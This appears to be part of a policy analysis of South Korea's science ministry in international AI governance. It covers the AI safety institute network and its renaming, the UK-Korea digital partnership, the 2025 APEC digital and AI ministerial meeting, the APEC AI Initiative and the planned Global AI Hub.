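CSIS credits "the Korean and UK organizers" with securing this statement. Because CSIS is outside both governments, this is better evidence than South Korea has for most of its claims to influence. However, CSIS does not separate MSIT's work from DSIT's, and the idea of a safety institute came from Britain and the United States. South Korea had only announced that it would set one up.

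The network began work six months later, on 21 November 2024, in San Francisco. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), its members wrote that they were building on the Seoul statement. They planned to cooperate in four areas:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems
- common practices for testing, including joint tests
- shared approaches to interpreting test results
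- help for countries at all levels of development to take part

The membership differed slightly from the signatories in Seoul. Kenya joined, while Germany and Italy were not separate members, although the European Commission took part. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened the same month, so it was among the least experienced members.

### South Korea's bid to lead the network

The United States led the global AI safety institute network at first. On 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, Yoo Sang-im said that South Korea would propose taking over. *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*, a news article by Choonsik Yoo (2025), described the plan as part of an effort to play a larger role in global debates on AI governance.

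The proposal was ambitious for a ministry whose institute was less than three months old, but the timing made sense. A new American administration had taken office in January and was much less interested in AI safety, so the network's leadership might soon be vacant. South Korea could also point out that the network's founding text was named after Seoul.

Two weeks after the summit, Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of the Korean institute, said that uncertainty about the network could last a few more months. He thought the network was in less danger than it appeared, because its members had held all their planned events in Paris and agreed to meet in Vancouver in July. Choonsik Yoo reported his remarks in *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says* (2025).

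At the July meeting in Canada, the members agreed to keep working together even though their governments' approaches were diverging. The head of the Korean institute told Choonsik Yoo (2025), in an interview for *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that they also expected Britain to take over from the United States after November. South Korea's bid had therefore failed within six months. It is not clear whether Yoo Sang-im formally made the proposal in Paris, or whether the other members rejected it or just preferred Britain. Britain was the obvious alternative because it had started the summits and had one of the two oldest institutes.

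In July, the members also discussed renaming the network. Britain had already renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The head of the Korean institute said that some members had opposed a similar change and that it had not gone through. He does not seem to have said publicly whether South Korea was one of them. His institute has kept "safety" in its name, which is a weak hint that it was.

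The opposition did not last, and in early December 2025 members met in San Diego and confirmed that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, found the word "re-focus" in a draft document. The Korean institute's July account shows that the new name was contested, but the British announcement does not mention this.

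### What the network does now

The title of coordinator sounds administrative, but it comes with influence over what the network writes. After San Diego, Britain's institute published a summary of what the members agreed on and said that it would lead the drafting of more detailed guidance in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* covers points such as these:

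- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best possible performance and measuring how it performs in ordinary use.
- They should check results across languages and cultures.

Whether a test measures a model's best-case or ordinary performance matters a great deal for safety. A model may fail a dangerous task when an evaluator asks once in plain words, but succeed with better instructions or software tools. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a test with too little of it will make the model look safer than it is. The members had not agreed on how much to publish when a test reveals a dangerous ability, or on how to test a complete AI system rather than just the model inside it.

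The point about languages suits South Korea, which has sought the same thing in its agreements with AI companies. But it is weak evidence of Korean influence, because the members had recognised that linguistic diversity was important when the network launched, and several of them work in languages other than English.

American influence is easier to find. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network. The members completed their first joint guidance in July 2026, building on an existing NIST document. According to the network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test systems they did not develop.

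The members met in Seoul that month, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The conference probably explains the choice of city, since the San Diego meeting was also held alongside one. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions British evaluation tools shown in Seoul but no specific Korean contribution. Members have also written a series of posts on good practice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists posts from the EU, France and Singapore as well as its own, but none from South Korea.

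Staffing may be part of the reason. The Korean institute had six people doing technical evaluations in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). The South Korean outlet also reported that the institute's budget and computing power were far below those of Britain, the United States and Japan. A team of six can join shared tests and contribute Korean-language expertise, but it would struggle to both run a ten-member network and test new models at home.

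The institute, which has few staff, has also sought help from companies. IANS's *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reported that the institute's June 2026 memorandum with OpenAI made South Korea the fourth country with such a partnership, after the United States, Britain and Japan. MSIT said the two sides would prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security.

### Has the partnership moved on from the summits?

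The two ministries' own forum has had less publicity than the network. In March 2024, they planned to hold the first forum that year, along with a joint committee on science and technology. An MSIT vice minister and Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired the committee's meeting on 12 November 2024, according to the UK government's *A joint statement from the UK and Republic of Korea* (2024). The first forum must also have met, because the governments called the next one the second, but its date and results do not seem to be public.

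The second forum took place in Seoul on 16 December 2025. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, led the DSIT delegation, and Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong led MSIT's. They reviewed two years of cooperation on infrastructure, innovation, standards and security (UK government, *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum*, 2025).

The passage on AI begins with growth and infrastructure, then turns to safety. The governments said the two institutes "continue to work closely through" the network and will carry on with research and develop joint initiatives on new risks. They did not name a joint test, set a date or mention money.

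Other parts of the statement are more specific. Experts on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, had met in Seoul in November and would meet again in London in January. A semiconductor forum had taken place in February. Five British AI companies had come to Seoul with venture capital firms to look for partners. A joint programme on technical standards had also finished. Its report, *ROK-UK partnership on building capacity in digital and critical technologies standards* (Lee, Zoo and colleagues, 2025), treats standards as a field of national competition. South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance, not MSIT, published the report.

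The UK government's *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership 2025* (2025) does not mention the summits. The statement covers the previous 12 months and priorities for 2026, which explains why it omits the Seoul summit. But the New Delhi summit was only two months away, and the two governments, which had jointly run the second summit, announced no shared aim for the fourth. The statement's closing hope for a "secure, innovative, and inclusive digital future" comes closest to the language of the Seoul summit, which used "safe" instead of "secure".

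This could be seen as progress, because summits are good at getting governments to start work that specialists can then continue without ministers. The network has continued through a change of American government and a change of name, and it has produced guidance that evaluators can use. Its members also still use the summits to meet, as they did in Paris and planned to do again in New Delhi.

On a less flattering interpretation, Britain and South Korea stopped sponsoring the summits together once they no longer had one to host. They took different sides over the Paris declaration, and neither has hosted a summit since Seoul. A group of ten does the technical work, with Britain as coordinator and South Korea as an ordinary member.

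The second interpretation fits the evidence better, although "lapsed" is too harsh, since the two governments promised to co-host one summit and did so. They do cooperate on technical work, but the 2025 statement contains little evidence that this cooperation has deepened between the two countries themselves, and its firmest commitments concern telecommunications. A third forum could change this assessment. None appears to have taken place by early December 2026, but the second was also held late in the year.

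## What did the ministry achieve as host of the 2025 APEC meeting on AI?

MSIT co-hosted an AI summit with its British counterpart in 2024. In 2025 it chaired an international meeting on AI alone, because South Korea held that year's presidency of APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation). The United States, China and Russia all belong to APEC, so the ministry needed wording that governments with very different views of AI could accept.

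### How APEC works

APEC has 21 members, known as "economies" because Taiwan and Hong Kong take part alongside China. They decide by consensus and adopt no binding rules. At the 2025 meeting, APEC's executive director, Eduardo Pedrosa, said its role was to spread ideas and experience, not to set mandatory rules. His remarks appear in the Taiwanese delegation's report, *參加亞太經濟合作（APEC）電信暨資訊工作小組第71次會議暨數位部長會議報告書* (黃, 葉 and 沈, 2025).

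APEC's host changes every year. The host picks the themes, chairs the main meetings and leads the drafting of joint texts. As at the OECD, the need for consensus limits what the host can put into a text.

### The meeting in Incheon

The APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting ran from 4 to 6 August 2025 in Incheon. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had become science minister the month before, chaired the ministers' talks on the first day.

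All 21 economies took part, although only 15 had sent delegates to the working group that met in Incheon the week before. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, represented the United States. China sent a vice minister of industry and information technology, and Japan sent a vice minister of internal affairs and communications, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth* (2025).

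Officials had finished the joint statement before the ministers arrived. MSIT said that working-level talks began in February, when Bae's predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, was minister. Hayun Kang of the Korea Information Society Development Institute led the final stage. She chaired three online sessions and then a full day of talks on 2 August, when delegates went through the text paragraph by paragraph, as 黃 and colleagues describe. Much of the credit therefore belongs to Kang and to the officials who began the work under Yoo.

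On 5 August the South Korean government and the World Bank held a Global Digital and AI Forum for officials, companies and researchers. Google and the South Korean internet companies Kakao and Naver had stands. That week Meta also held a breakfast on open-source AI, Amazon held one on satellite internet, and Kratsios spoke at a trade association's breakfast on removing obstacles to the use of AI across borders.

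### What the ministers agreed

The joint statement, published by APEC (2025), follows the three themes that South Korea chose for the meeting.

On innovation, the ministers called for the "secure adoption of a broad range of technologies in a responsible manner". They encouraged members to use AI for economic growth, with a "proactive, balanced, and human-centered approach" to the workforce, education and training. They also supported sharing information on digital policies that help trade and investment.

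The passage on connectivity is mostly about internet access. The ministers stressed the need to narrow digital divides within and between economies, and recommended upgrading infrastructure in an "energy and resource efficient manner". In Incheon, the South Korean speaker promoted low-power AI chips, as Lee Jong-ho and Yoo had done at earlier summits. But APEC's business advisory council was also pressing governments about the energy used by data centres, so the reference to efficiency is weak evidence of South Korean influence.

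The ministers emphasised "robust policy and risk management strategies" to protect businesses, individuals and workers from digital threats. They supported "continued work" on trust, safety and fairness in the use of digital technologies such as AI, and promised to keep cooperating on data flows.

These verbs are mild even for a voluntary text. Apart from restating an older commitment to APEC's long-term vision, the ministers used the word "commit" once, in reference to "exploring collaborative approaches". They also seldom singled out AI. The phrase "ICT and digital technologies such as AI" occurs five times, and most of the text around it would apply equally well to broadband or cloud computing.

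The ministers left out major topics, including the risks of the most advanced models, pre-release testing, incident reporting and any means of enforcement. They also did not mention deepfakes or misinformation, although both came up in the safety session, according to the Asia Business Daily. They left out human rights, democratic values and accountability, all of which are in the OECD AI Principles. APEC's mixed membership does not fully explain their absence, since G20 ministers, including China's, had endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text in 2019.

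### Disputes over wording and over war

Bae acknowledged after the meeting that members had disagreed over some expressions, but said that delegates had resolved the differences (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *APEC AI ministerial meeting reaches joint statement in welcome sign*). Bae does not seem to have said which expressions.

The headings may show which expressions were disputed. South Korea had called the third session "Creating a Safe and Trustworthy Digital and AI Ecosystem", but the heading in the joint statement has "Safe, Secure and Reliable" instead of "Safe and Trustworthy". "Universal and Meaningful Digital Connectivity" also became "Digital Connectivity for All". The original terms remain in the body of the statement, so if these were the disputed expressions, South Korea gave up little.

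Members argued more openly about the war in Ukraine. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan condemned Russia's invasion in their speeches on AI and innovation. The Russian delegate replied that APEC was a forum for economic and technical cooperation and should not deal with geopolitics. 黃 and colleagues do not say who raised Gaza.

Russia would have blocked any criticism of itself in the joint statement, so Bae addressed the wars in a separate chair's statement, which a host can issue without every member's consent. He noted there, in a text also published by APEC (2025), that "some delegations expressed their views" on Ukraine and Gaza, and that others did not consider APEC a forum for resolving such issues. He took no side and called consensus APEC's "most important tool". This was sensible chairing, because it recorded the objections of governments that wanted to condemn the war and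 still allowed all 21 members to adopt the text on technology.

### Was it APEC's first such meeting?

MSIT called the event the first meeting of APEC's digital and AI ministers, and APEC's announcement (2025) also called it a "first-ever" meeting.

Other governments counted the meeting as the eleventh in an existing series, APEC's meetings of telecommunications and information ministers (TELMIN). The previous one took place in Kuala Lumpur in 2015. *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN11)* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, uses this number. The Taiwanese delegation used it too, and Chinese officials were already planning a "TELMIN 12". In the joint statement, the participants described themselves as the ministers responsible for telecommunications, ICT and digital policy.

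The 2025 meeting was the eleventh in its series and the first with AI in its title. The new name reflected a real change, as AI had become a main subject for ministers who used to concentrate on networks and cyber security. But MSIT could have made the better claim that South Korea revived the series after a ten-year lapse and got every member to attend.

### How much did American and Chinese agreement matter?

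MSIT also said the statement was significant because leading AI powers, including the United States and China, had agreed on the direction of AI policy. The South Korean press repeated the ministry's assessment.

In Incheon, the United States and China accepted the same text, six months after the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration, which China had signed. The two governments were competing hard over AI, and a host that had pushed for stronger language could easily have ended up with no joint statement.

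However, the two governments gave up very little. Kratsios came to Incheon less than two weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The American delegation told the other ministers that it would oppose overly cautious regulation. In the safety session, it promoted a new programme to export American AI systems, from chips to applications, and warned that adversaries might steal or misuse advanced technology. According to the summary by 黃 and colleagues, China's speaker described the country's mobile networks and its use of AI in manufacturing, medicine and education, and China did not speak in the safety session.

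None of this required the United States and China to settle a disagreement. The ministers left out chips and export controls, where American and Chinese policies clash most directly. The two countries had already agreed to stronger language on AI's dangers in the Bletchley Declaration. In Incheon, they showed they could still sign a text together after the change of American government, but "agreement on the direction of AI policy" overstates the result.

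### The leaders' AI initiative

In the Incheon statement, ministers commended work on "an APEC AI initiative, under the leadership of Korea". South Korea wanted APEC's leaders to adopt the initiative at their summit in Gyeongju that autumn. Yoon Seongmee, who chaired APEC's senior officials that year, told the ministers it would be APEC's first region-wide framework for cooperation on AI.

APEC leaders adopted the *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)* at their meeting of 31 October to 1 November 2025. The initiative has three goals: to help economies transition to AI, to build skills, and to attract investment in data centres, networks and power supplies (APEC, 2025).

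These measures are also voluntary. Leaders encouraged each economy to review its readiness for AI and AI's effects. They also encouraged members to exchange policies, train civil servants and workers, help small firms adopt AI, and teach the public to use it responsibly. They acknowledged members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies", which is hard to reconcile with MSIT's claim in August that the major powers had agreed on a direction.

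The initiative goes further than the Incheon statement in two respects. It has a timetable, under which two APEC groups will review progress at a joint meeting every year and carry out a final review in 2030. It also mentions a new institution, an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training, innovation and information sharing. But no other member has to pay for the centre or use it. The leaders only "acknowledge" South Korea's decision to set it up, and they specify that it will be "self-funded and independently operated by Korea".

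In Incheon, ministers had listed "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" as the keys to sharing the benefits of digital technology. The leaders used almost the same list for AI but left out "safety". Neither "safety" nor "risk" appears anywhere in their initiative, although South Korea, which presided, had hosted the Seoul summit on AI safety 17 months earlier. It is unclear who asked to drop the word. The United States is a plausible candidate given its position in Incheon, and "safety" was also missing from the New Delhi declaration three months after the initiative.

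MSIT can claim some credit for the initiative because ministers supported it at the ministry's meeting, but the presidential office and the officials who ran South Korea's APEC year also played a large part. President Lee Jae-myung promoted the initiative in a speech to business leaders on 29 October, as Financial News' *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative' [Gyeongju APEC]* (2025) reported.

At home, the summit led to plans for an Asia-Pacific AI hub, which would be a special district for AI. The government intended to start work on the district's budget and on regulatory changes in the second half of 2026, according to *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다* (박, 2026). It is not clear whether the district will house the centre that the leaders acknowledged.

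China took over as APEC host in 2026. Its delegates had said in Incheon that they planned a twelfth ministers' meeting to continue the discussion of digital technology and AI, but they had not yet set a date or place. It is uncertain how far China then advanced the South Korean initiative. A second ministerial meeting within a year or so would at least suggest that South Korea had restarted the series for good. The yearly progress reviews will show whether the initiative is changing what members do.

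### The World Bank's summit in Seoul

MSIT kept working with the World Bank after the Incheon forum. In October 2026 the two hosted the Global AI and Digital Summit in Seoul, the first the bank held outside the United States. About 900 people from some 160 countries attended, the most since the bank started the annual event in 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance minister pledges support for global 'AI basic society'* (2026), which took the figures from South Korea's finance ministry.

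Bae and Kim Sang-bu, the World Bank's vice president for digital transformation, co-chaired a ministers' meeting on 19 October. Ministers and vice ministers from more than 50 countries, including Mongolia, India and Kenya, discussed access to digital services, the use of AI in government and the growth of local AI industries. 박 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* that they agreed cooperation should keep developing countries from being left behind.

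The audience was quite different from the one at the AI safety summits. Many of these governments have no companies that build advanced models, and they want computing power, skills and money more than rules for frontier developers. South Korea's own history makes it persuasive to them. Finance minister Lee Hyoung-il reminded the summit that the country had once received aid and had used technology to develop.

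### Has the Global AI Hub opened?

At the ministers' meeting, Bae said that a "Global AI Hub" would soon launch in South Korea. The government wants international organisations to work together there on problems such as climate change, health, food supply, jobs and refugees. Nine organisations are due to take part, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Health Organization and the UN's development and refugee agencies, along with five development banks, including the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. The next day, Lee Hyoung-il described an AI hub with six development banks, so either the number had changed or the two ministries were counting differently.

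South Korea signed letters of intent with six UN bodies in Geneva in March 2026, and senior figures from nine organisations attended a ceremony in May, according to ETNews' *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), a column that compares the planned UN global AI hub to a Geneva for the age of AI. The heads of the ITU, the International Labour Organization and the UN Development Programme came to Seoul. That is a strong turnout for a project without a building, but a letter of intent does not oblige an organisation to send staff or money.

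The hub had not opened by late November 2026, and the government had not chosen a city. Officials in Incheon, which wants to host it, expected a call for bids in December, proposals in January and a decision around February 2027, according to *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026). Bae's "soon" could refer to an office or a formal launch, since the government was also setting up an office in South Korea, but the campus is not close to opening.

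The financing is also unsettled. Parliament approved 500 million won (a few hundred thousand US dollars) in a 2026 supplementary budget to select the site, but this does not cover running the campus. ETNews reported in June that MSIT and the National Information Society Agency are in charge of the selection. South Korea will probably bear much of the cost of the campus, as it has promised to do for the Asia-Pacific AI Center, but there appears to be no public information on how the government, the UN bodies and the banks would split it.

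Most of the hub's planned work consists of projects in which staff from the organisations would share data and models, develop AI tools and try them out in practice. The South Korean government also wants the hub to help lead global norms and standards for AI, according to ZDNet Korea's report on a lunch that Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong held for ambassadors on 7 October.

The projects are the more realistic aim. Nothing announced so far would give the hub power to make rules, and the participating organisations answer to their own member states. The ITU, for example, adopts technical standards through its own procedures, wherever its staff work. The hub could still affect standards indirectly if tools developed there spread through UN agencies and become common practice. That would take years and depend on how many people the organisations send.

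### Meetings that others run

MSIT is a guest or a bystander at other intergovernmental meetings on AI. On 1 September 2026, Bae presented South Korea's AI policies and its large investment plan for data centres, semiconductors and AI-controlled machines at the G20 innovation ministers' meeting, which the United States hosted in North Carolina. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's science minister attends G20 Innovation Ministerial event* (2026), MSIT said participants planned to adopt a ministerial statement afterwards. MSIT did not identify any proposal by Bae for the statement.

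South Korea has a more important role at the UN, but a diplomat outside MSIT holds it. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, as co-chair of the 2027 Global Dialogue on AI Governance, together with the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis. The General Assembly created the dialogue in August 2025 to bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The next session will take place on 3–4 May 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

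Cha has begun asking member states what they want from the New York session, and more than 100 people attended the first consultation, as Edaily's *韓 주재 유엔 'AI 글로벌 대화' 준비 시동…첫 협의에 100여명 참석* (2026) reported in November. MSIT may well supply expertise, but Cha and his co-chair will lead the preparations.
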